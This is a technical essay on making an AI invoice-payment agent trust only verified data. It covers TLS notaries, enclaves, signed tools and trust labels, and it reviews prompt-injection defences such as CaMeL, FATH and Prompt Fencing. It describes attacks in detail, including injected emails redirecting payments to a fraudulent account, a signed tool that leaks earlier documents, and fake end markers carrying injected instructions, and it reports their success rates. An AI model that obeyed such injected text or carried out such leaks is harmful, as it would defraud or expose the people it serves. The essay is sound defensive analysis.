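TLSNotary and DECO prevent the client from forging the transcript by splitting the key between the client and a second party, the notary. Together they act as one TLS client, and the server runs ordinary TLS.

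The one-message MAC from earlier, with tag = (a·m + b) mod 101, shows how this works. The server's key is again a = 17 and b = 42. The contractor holds 60 as its share of a and 90 as its share of b, and the notary holds 58 and 53. The shares add up to the key, since 60 + 58 ≡ 17 (mod 101) and 90 + 53 ≡ 42 (mod 101).

1. The server sends account 12 with the tag 44.
2. The contractor can't check the tag yet. He passes the message and the tag to the notary.
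3. The notary reveals 58 and 53.
4. The contractor adds the shares, gets 17 and 42, and checks the tag.

To cheat, the contractor would have to pass on account 20 with tag 79 in step 2. He doesn't know the full key yet, so he can only guess among 101 equally likely tags. He can compute the tag after step 3, but the notary already has his answer by then. In the real protocols he passes on encrypted data, so the notary never learns the account number.

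The contractor and the notary can build this split key during the handshake. In an ordinary handshake, the server picks a secret number s and sends the curve point sB, and the client does the same with its own number. In DECO, the notary picks v and sends vB to the contractor, who picks p and sends the sum pB + vB to the server. The server multiplies this sum by s. The contractor can compute p(sB) and the notary can compute v(sB). These two points add up to the server's result, but neither the contractor nor the notary knows the total.

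They then turn the two points into shares of the session keys without revealing them to each other. They do this with secure two-party computation, in which two computers evaluate a function on secret inputs and learn only the output. This is slow because they process the function one logic gate at a time, and deriving the keys takes 779,213 AND gates.

The request needs a tag too, so the two parties must cooperate again. Where the connection uses HMAC, Zhang and colleagues save work by having the parties jointly compute SHA-256's internal state after the key block and give it to the client. The client can then continue the inner hash alone, and only the short outer hash needs both parties. TLS 1.3 no longer allows HMAC to protect records this way. With AES-GCM, a common alternative, one key both encrypts and authenticates, so the parties must process the entire request together.

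Zhang and colleagues measured DECO between data centres in Ohio and Oregon. The handshake took 2.85 seconds, plus about 10 seconds of preparation that the two parties could do in advance. Protecting the request took 2.5 seconds with HMAC. With AES-GCM it took 1.2 seconds for 256 bytes and 9.1 seconds for 2 kilobytes.

### What the client reveals afterwards

At the end of the session, the notary signs an attestation that fixes what the two sides exchanged without revealing it. The contractor can then reveal the server's answer and the invoice number he asked for, while hiding the API key in his request. To reveal the whole answer, he can hand over the key that encrypted it. Hiding parts of it requires zero-knowledge proofs, which took 4 to 13 seconds to generate in DECO's three example applications.

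Selective disclosure also lets a client quote out of context. If one API response lists several invoices, the contractor could reveal INV-1042 from one entry and ACCT-9999 from another, and both would be genuine. DECO can prove where a piece of text sits in the JSON, but the payment agent could more easily require the complete record.

### If the notary and the client collude

If the notary helps the contractor, the protection fails. They can open a genuine session with the invoice server, add their shares together, and replace the server's answer with one naming ACCT-9999. The forged answer has a valid tag and the notary signs the attestation, so the payment agent cannot detect the change.

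TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) concludes that whoever needs convincing should take part in the session if they can. The payment agent could act as the notary while the contractor looks up the invoice. The agent would then know the notary was honest and wouldn't need to trust anyone else about what the server sent.

An auditor who arrives a year later can't join a session that is already over, so he has to trust whoever acted as notary at the time. If the company was the client, it can't have been the notary, since it would have held both shares. The company can't know in advance which payments will lead to a dispute, so it has to use an outside notary for every lookup that might matter.

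The auditor can reduce the risk from a corrupt notary by requiring attestations from several notaries. Suppose each of three notaries has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, and the auditor accepts a record if two of them agree. The chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03%. The client would have to look up the invoice once with each notary. If one company secretly runs all three, their chances of being corrupt are not independent and the 0.03% figure does not hold.

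### Cost of the notary, and a faster version

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the shared-key method with a faster one on three simulated connections. The request was one kilobyte long and the response two kilobytes, and the times are means of ten runs:

| Connection | Shared keys | Forwarding notary |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

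With shared keys, the client has to upload about 30 megabytes, roughly 340,000 times the length of the invoice record, before the handshake begins. At 5 megabits per second, this takes about 52 seconds.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains the faster method. The contractor has the complete session keys, as in ordinary TLS, but all his traffic goes through the notary, who records it but can't decrypt it. Afterwards the contractor proves in zero knowledge that the recording belongs to a genuine TLS handshake and decrypts to the text he shows. He can still make valid tags, but he can't change the recording.

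This method can also be defeated if an accomplice controls the network between the notary and the server. The contractor can give him the session keys, and he can then forge a server response containing ACCT-9999 before the notary records anything. With shared keys, the accomplice couldn't make a valid tag. The notary also learns which server the contractor is using. Some servers block requests from data centres, where a notary would probably run.

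Both methods currently work only with TLS 1.2. PSE, the group that develops the software, lists TLS 1.3 support as paused in the *TLSNotary* roadmap. Neither method can yet prove what an invoice server returned if that server accepts only TLS 1.3.

### Attested hardware runs the client

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, often called an enclave or a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement about which program is running there. This makes it possible to replace the notary with a machine:

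1. The processor loads the client program into the enclave and hashes it.
2. The program creates a signing key pair, and the processor signs the program's digest together with the new public key.
3. The program opens a TLS connection to `invoices.example` and checks the certificate. The rest of the machine carries only encrypted traffic.
4. The program signs the answer with its private key.
5. The payment agent checks the processor's statement using the manufacturer's public key, compares the digest with that of the program it expects, and then checks the signature on the answer.

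Town Crier, an early system that supplies web data to programs on blockchains, follows this plan. *Katal* (2019), a proposed framework for financial contracts, describes how Town Crier's enclave makes the HTTPS connections while an ordinary program outside handles the network traffic. According to Zhang and colleagues, Town Crier takes about 0.6 seconds for a task similar to one that takes DECO 14 to 19 seconds.

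Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, cut the time for its payment checks from about thirty seconds to under one second by moving them from TLS proofs to enclaves in Amazon's cloud. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) reports this and calls it "a real win", although the project would have preferred Peer to stay with TLS proofs.

The payment agent now has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the program. The processor would also issue a genuine statement for a program that signs any text its owner supplies, so somebody has to read the code that hashes to the expected digest. The enclave handles the invoice and the API key unencrypted, so a flaw in the hardware could expose both.

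Someone with physical access to the machine could also extract its keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the cost of one such attack, TEE.fail, at $1,000 and the time at 15 minutes. If the contractor keeps the machine in his own office, he could extract the keys and sign ACCT-9999 without an accomplice. If the machine is in a large cloud provider's data centre, he would need help from someone inside. The payment agent should therefore also find out where the machine is, though the processor's statement may not show this.

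### Tests with agents

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, applied these methods to agents whose operators might lie about what the agents did, as the contractor might. They timed calls to five models, with a 500-byte request and a one-kilobyte response. The attested proxy in their test is an enclave that forwards the call, and the notary uses TLSNotary with shared keys. These are the mean times in seconds:

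| Model | Direct | Attested proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues say the notary's overhead is typically below three times the direct call. This is true of every first message, but by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still below that level. The time grows because an agent resends the whole conversation to the model with each request, and outgoing data is slow to notarise. An invoice lookup is short every time, so its overhead should stay closer to that of a first message.

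The conditions were also favourable, since the notary was about 5 milliseconds away on a very fast link and the software prepared the next session while the current one was running. Elsewhere in the paper, a single notarised call to Mistral 3B takes 2.69 seconds instead of 1.33, probably because the longer time includes the preparation.

Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that combines the two methods. It fetches public market prices through an attested proxy and notarises its calls to the model, which contain an API key and might contain private instructions. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds through the proxy. By the same reasoning, an invoice lookup should be notarised because it contains bank details and a credential.

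Running the notary inside an enclave increased the total time for 32 messages by 12%, from 136 to 152 seconds. A contractor who wanted a false attestation would then have to break the enclave as well as persuade the notary's operator to collude, and the notary still couldn't read the invoice. The added delay seems small for making collusion harder.

Their system doesn't prevent replay, as they acknowledge. The contractor could present a notarised answer from before Northfield Paper closed ACCT-0500. The payment agent could prevent this by choosing a nonce and telling the contractor to put it in an extra header of his request. Web servers usually ignore headers they don't recognise, so the nonce shouldn't affect the API's answer. The attestation covers the request, so the contractor could reveal the nonce along with the answer.

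Relays remain a problem for notaries. If the contractor reaches the invoice server through `gateway.example`, his TLS session is with the gateway, and the notary can attest only to what the gateway sent. Placing the notary between the gateway and the server doesn't fit well either, because the gateway and the agent may each supply part of the request. *TrustedARI* (2026) proposes a new protocol for agents that work through a routing service. It argues that existing notary designs would either reveal the plaintext to the service or struggle to assemble a request with parts from both the service and the agent.

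For routine payments, a direct lookup and the company's own signed receipts seem sufficient, with a daily digest sent to the auditor. A notary makes more sense when a contractor supplies the record or the payment is large, since a few extra seconds hardly matter in those cases. If the provider is willing to sign its answers, that is better than any of these methods, because nobody has to trust a notary, gateway or processor to report what the server sent.

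## What a valid signature does not show about the data

Suppose `invoices.example` signs its answers, and the host program has the right public key, a fresh nonce and a minimum security level that rules out stripping. A valid signature on the answer about INV-1042 shows only that someone used the private key on these exact bytes. To conclude that its agent can safely pay the account in that answer, the company also has to make assumptions about people, records and software, any of which can be false.

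### Valid signatures on harmful data

In each of these cases, every signature check succeeds and the company still loses money or data:

| What happens | What the signature correctly shows | The premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker emails the company that Northfield Paper now uses ACCT-9999, and the mail service signs a faithful copy for the agent | The mail service returned this email | The signer stands behind what the text says |
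| A fraudster gets a clerk to edit the payee database, and the server then signs the edited record | The server returned this record | The record was correct when the server read it |
| An intruder takes control of the invoice server and has it sign a false record | The server's key signed this record | Only the honest operator decides what the key signs |
| A publisher signs a tool that does its job but also contains hidden code | The publisher released exactly this software | The software does only what its description says |

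None of these attackers has to break the cryptography, so a longer key or a better signature scheme wouldn't stop them.

When an attacker writes an email, a mail service that copies it exactly still delivers the attacker's text. Checking the sender helps only a little, because although many mail domains sign their outgoing messages, an attacker can register a domain and sign messages from it.

If Northfield Paper's bank had signed the account details before the clerk received them, the signature would expose the edit to the database. The company would then depend on the bank having the right details.

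A nonce doesn't stop the intruder on the server, since he receives each request and can put its nonce into a fresh false answer.

### What AEX does not prove

Designers of signing schemes often state these limits themselves. *AEX*, the proposal for signing model responses, includes a table of what its signatures prove and don't prove. They can prove that a trusted signer tied an answer to a request, that a stream arrived complete and in order, and that any authorised changes form an unbroken signed chain. The same table lists five things they don't prove, and each has a counterpart for a signed invoice record:

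| *AEX* does not prove that | For the invoice record, this leaves open whether |
|---|---|
| The response is true | Northfield Paper owns ACCT-1111 |
| The provider used a particular version of the model | The server ran the version of its software that the provider had tested |
| There were no hidden prompts, private data sources or server-side policy texts | The server consulted only the payee database |
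| The client can see every intermediate version of the output | The company can inspect the record as it was before a gateway changed it |
| An authorised change was correct, reasonable or minimal | The gateway removed only the phone number |

A valid signature does not show which model produced a response, which is a practical problem for users of unofficial model services. *AEX* cites an audit in which 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of which model was answering. An operator who secretly substitutes a cheaper model could sign every response with their own key, and all the signatures would be valid. A customer would need other evidence to detect the substitution, such as a statistical comparison with the real model's answers.

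### A signed tool that leaks data

The hidden-code case differs from the others because the signature covers software instead of an answer. It has happened outside the laboratory, in the widely used compression program XZ. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in XZ releases that a maintainer had signed.

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote a tool that reads scanned documents by sending them to an outside text-recognition service, `ocr.example`, and tested what it could do to an agent. Company policy allowed financial documents to go there, but not personnel or board documents. The tool carried a valid Ed25519 signature, and the host had pinned the publisher's key.

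A host usually starts a local MCP tool once and keeps it running for the whole session, so one process receives the input of every call. The hidden routine used this as follows:

1. The agent asked the tool to summarise a personnel document and a board document.
2. The tool did so and kept copies in memory.
3. The agent asked it to process an invoice.
4. The tool sent the invoice to `ocr.example`, as it should, and added the earlier documents to the same request.

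Aun and colleagues ran this tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a runtime defence from Meta that limits which files, programs and network destinations a tool may use. They tested seven configurations three times each, and the tool leaked data in all 21 runs. A cruder tool that sent the documents straight to an unlisted server failed in all 12 runs with the defence's kernel-level controls on. The defence worked as designed, but it controls where a tool may send data and doesn't check what each request contains.

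The company could try to find the hidden code before installing the tool. Aun and colleagues prepared 52 signed releases with hidden code and disguised them. A code scan then flagged only one. A trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28 but missed several that stayed dormant or waited for a trigger.

### Isolating a tool from data it could leak

Aun and colleagues propose a defence, germline execution, that doesn't require anyone to recognise hidden code. Each document x has a set of labels ℓ(x), and each destination d has a set of clearances c(d). A document may reach a destination only if

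ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d),

which means that the destination has clearance for every label on the document. Suppose one call involves an invoice labelled {finance} and a salary sheet labelled {hr}. The agent has clearance for both labels, and `ocr.example` only for finance. The call then runs like this:

1. The host makes a copy of the tool from a clean process that has never held user data, and gives it only the invoice. A trusted program called the broker forwards this copy's request to `ocr.example`.
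2. The host makes another clean copy and gives it both documents. This copy produces the result for the agent. The broker compares its request to `ocr.example` with the earlier one but never sends it.
3. The host discards each copy when it finishes.

The hidden routine still runs in both copies, but it can't send the salary sheet to `ocr.example` because one copy has the sheet and only the other can reach that address. Documents from earlier calls disappeared along with the copies that held them.

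They compared this with other protections on 51 attack cases, with three trials of each. The first five rows of the table are the alternatives:

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus labels on the tool's replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
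| Germline execution with one copy for all destinations | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

The 5.9% comes from a weakened version of their own method, which shows that giving each destination its own copy matters. This comparison doesn't include MCPGuard-Dynamic, although the limits on files and destinations are the same type.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, since Aun and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves. They detected leaks by planting random markers in the documents and searching the outgoing traffic for them in several encodings. They could have missed a leak in some other encoding. Their mathematical proof is stronger evidence, because it covers any hidden code and any encoding, but it depends on these assumptions:

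- A copy can communicate only through the broker, and the copies run one at a time. The proof doesn't cover information that a tool reveals through the timing of its requests.
- The clean process really contains no user data.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the labels and the signature check are all correct.
- Function names, arguments and document names are public. If an agent puts someone's salary in an argument instead of a labelled document, the tool may send it to any permitted destination.
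- A reply from an outside service may contain anything that the service had clearance to see, so the broker labels it accordingly.

They also assume that the broker controls the tool's clock and random numbers. They need this only to prove afterwards that a tool misbehaved, not to prevent the leak.

Isolation adds little time. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and 31 of the 33 calls in the harmless session needed only one. In another test, of 780 calls to four official MCP servers, the outputs matched those of the unprotected servers apart from the current time. The median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds.

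Germline execution protects secrets but wouldn't protect the invoice payment. A signed invoice tool with hidden code could return ACCT-9999 to the agent without leaking anything, because the agent has clearance to see the tool's reply. Aun and colleagues note that harmful commands, such as deleting a file, also need a separate control on the agent's actions.

### Trust labels for verified data

Verifying the origin of data is still useful because the host program can then attach trust labels to values and use them to enforce rules about what each value may influence. Without the signature check, a relay could put its own account number in an answer, and the program would give that number the invoice server's label.

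The label should depend on who could have written each field, and not just on who signed the message. A signed invoice record may contain an account number that the payee database supplied and a note that the supplier typed:

| Data | Who could have written it | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|
| The `account` field of a signed invoice record | Whoever can edit the payee database | The destination of a payment |
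| The notes field of the same record | The supplier | A summary for the user |
| A signed copy of an email | Anyone | A summary for the user |
| The same account field without a valid signature | Anyone on the path | Nothing |

The host program also needs a rule for values that depend on several inputs. Let T(x) be 1 if x may determine where money goes, and 0 if it may not. A value computed from x and y then gets

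T(f(x, y)) = min(T(x), T(y)).

If a model reads the invoice record and the attacker's email together and then writes a payment call, everything in that call gets a 0, even if the account number is correct. The host program can't tell whether the email influenced the model. Under this rule, the agent couldn't make any payments after reading its mail.

The host program can avoid this by filling in the account number itself. The model outputs an instruction such as "pay the account in record 1", and the host program copies the number from the verified record, so the attacker's email can no longer supply one.

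An attacker's email might still influence which record the model chooses. If the attacker is also a supplier, the email could ask the agent to pay his invoice, which the company is disputing. The host program should therefore also require the invoice number to come from the employee's instruction or from a list of approved invoices.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which did better than the simpler prompt defences in Luo and colleagues' tests, applies this idea to the whole task. One model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any tool output. For INV-1042, the program might be:

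```python
invoice = get_invoice("INV-1042")
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the company's policy before every tool call. If the program needs information from free text, such as a date in an email, a second model extracts it. That model can't call any tools, so an injected instruction can at most make it return a wrong value, which still carries the email's label. The attacker can't add a line to the program because the program was written before the email was read.

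FIDES, a similar system from researchers at Microsoft, labels the data in an agent's loop for secrecy and trustworthiness. It can store an untrusted tool output in a variable, so that the planning model receives a reference to the output but not its contents.

CaMeL and FIDES both depend on correct labels. According to Aun and colleagues, both systems label a tool's reply mainly by which tool produced it and what went into the current call. A tool that remembers earlier calls can therefore return private data under the wrong label. In a test of CaMeL's published code, such a tool received a private email and returned its text in reply to a later, harmless call. CaMeL labelled the reply as public and allowed the agent to send it to an outsider, although it blocked the agent from sending the same email directly. The attack worked only if the company had declared that the tool had no side effects.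 Aun and colleagues had no FIDES code to test.

Labels also can't show that a trusted source is wrong. If the clerk has changed Northfield Paper's account to ACCT-9999, `invoice.account` still comes from the right server, carries the right label and passes the policy check.

### Comparing sources for an account number

The company can catch a false record in a trusted source by comparing the record with another source. Checking every field this way would be too much work, but mistakes are expensive in only a few invoice fields, chiefly the account number and the amount.

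If the host program has paid a supplier before, it can use the stored account number that someone had confirmed by telephone. Some banks also check whether the name on an account matches the name on the payment, which works even for a new supplier. A fraudster might still pass this check by opening an account under a similar name.

The sources used to check an account number have to be independent. Two APIs that read the same payee database will both return ACCT-9999 after the clerk's edit, each with a valid signature from a different key. If the company stores the account number on the invoice server, an intruder who controls that server might be able to change it too. An employee who calls the payee to confirm the account should use a phone number recorded before the change, because anyone who can change the account number can probably change the phone number in the same record.

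When two sources disagree, the host program should stop the payment and ask a person. If it let the model choose, an attacker could write a persuasive explanation for the new account into an email or the invoice's notes.

Checking data against a second source works for account numbers because another party knows the correct number. No second source can confirm that an email's wording is harmless, but an agent often has to read text like this to be useful.

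### Secret tags in FATH

Several proposals try to make the model itself distinguish trusted from untrusted text. The host program puts authentication marks in the prompt, and the model learns or is given a rule for treating them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version in *FATH*. For every request, the host program uses HMAC to generate five fresh tags. It puts the user's instruction between one pair of tags and the outside text between another. It then tells the model to answer the user between a third pair and to put any response to other instructions between a fourth. The last tag marks the model's reasoning. Ordinary software extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest.

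The attacker doesn't know the tags in advance, so he can't write a fake boundary that matches them. But these tags don't authenticate the text the way a MAC on the invoice record does. Here HMAC generates unpredictable strings, and the model must see the tags to use them. If the attacker can persuade the model to put his answer between the right tags, he doesn't have to forge one.

Wang and colleagues tested FATH on GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used three kinds of injected task with 100 examples each: returning a web address, answering an unrelated question and classifying a text. When the attacker knew how the defence worked, these were the ranges of success rates:

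| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61% to 84% | 60% to 98% |
| FATH | 0% | 26% to 34% |

On a second benchmark with 510 simulated tool attacks, FATH reduced the attack success rate to zero on both models. According to a model acting as judge, the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 on Llama 3.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the defence to see which ones mattered. Informed attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded in 6% to 18% of cases without the secret tags, and in 34% to 56% without the rules telling the model how to sort its answers. The tags helped, but the model's ability to follow the rules mattered more. They acknowledge that FATH relies on this ability and may work less well on models that have less of it.

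*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) reports that attacks on FATH still succeeded in 22% of cases with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in 42% when the task was to return a web address.

### Signed fences around parts of a prompt

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real digital signatures. The application wraps each part of the prompt in a fence, a pair of XML tags that state the type of content, its source and a trust rating. For a part with content C and metadata M, the signature is

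σ = Sign(private key, SHA-256(C || M)).

A gateway verifies every signature before the prompt goes to the model and rejects the whole prompt if any is invalid. The model doesn't check the signatures, and the gateway may remove them. Instructions at the start of the prompt tell the model never to follow commands in a fence rated "untrusted".

Peh tested this in October 2025 by having models rate restaurant reviews. Half of the reviews contained a false end marker followed by an instruction to output a rating of 100. Without fences, the attack succeeded in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 119 of 150 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With fences and the instructions to respect them, it succeeded in none of the 300 attempts.

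The signatures can't explain this result, because none of the 300 injected texts contained a forged fence for the gateway to reject. The improvement came from the fences as visible markup, from the instructions, or from both. Unsigned fences with the same instructions would probably have done equally well, but Peh didn't test them. The injected texts were also very similar, and Peh describes the result as a proof of concept that needs testing against more kinds of attack.

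Peh tested a forged fence once, using injected text that closed the untrusted fence and opened a false one rated "trusted". The gateway rejected it because its signature was invalid. If one host program assembles the whole prompt, it can prevent this attack without signatures by replacing every `<` in a tool output with a code that can't start a tag. Signed fences seem more useful when several machines each add part of the prompt and the gateway has to check which machine assigned each rating.

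### Why a model's compliance is not a cryptographic guarantee

The gateway blocks any prompt with a false signature, whatever the rest of the text says. The model receives the word "untrusted" in the same input as the attacker's text, and it uses both to calculate the probability of each possible next piece of output. Training has made the model likely to respect the mark, but the attacker's text can make that less likely. An attacker can look for wording that works by trial and error, without solving the hard mathematical problem that forging a signature requires.

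If the model follows an attacker's instruction inside a genuine "untrusted" fence with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability at least p, even if nobody can forge a fence. Replacing a 128-bit signature with a 256-bit one doesn't change p.

Training can make p small. *LTBD* (2026) trains a model to recognise four special delimiters that mark trusted and untrusted text. When attackers copied the delimiters, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 0.00% to 0.48%. This is a strong result, although the training had included the same types of forgery. It is also a measured rate, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.48% chance, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be about 91%. The chance of guessing a 256-bit MAC tag in 500 attempts would be about 2⁻²⁴⁷.

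Prompt injections usually succeed more often when attackers adapt them to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences, including Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

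*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks lasting up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds. A filter that checked the model's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. The attacker typed directly to the model, so the numbers may differ for text hidden in tool outputs.

Labelling tool outputs in the prompt is still worthwhile. Han (2026) found in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that models recognised malicious content markedly better when the agent labelled untrusted text by the channel it came through. The host program already knows which outputs it has verified, so adding such a label takes almost no extra work. But the company shouldn't let a payment depend on the model heeding the label.

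*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a text defence for the model together with a proved limit on who can authorise actions. The text defence stopped 94% of fixed attacks and did slightly worse against adaptive ones. Some attacks got the model to produce a translation or a haiku instead of its assigned output, but none could authorise an action.

The invoice agent can have a similar limit if its host program accepts a payment destination only from the `account` field of a verified record. A model that obeys the attacker's email could then write a misleading summary, but it couldn't send the 4,800 euros to ACCT-9999. If an employee has to approve the payment, the host program should show the account number from its verified copy of the record next to the one on file, so the employee doesn't have to rely on the model's summary.
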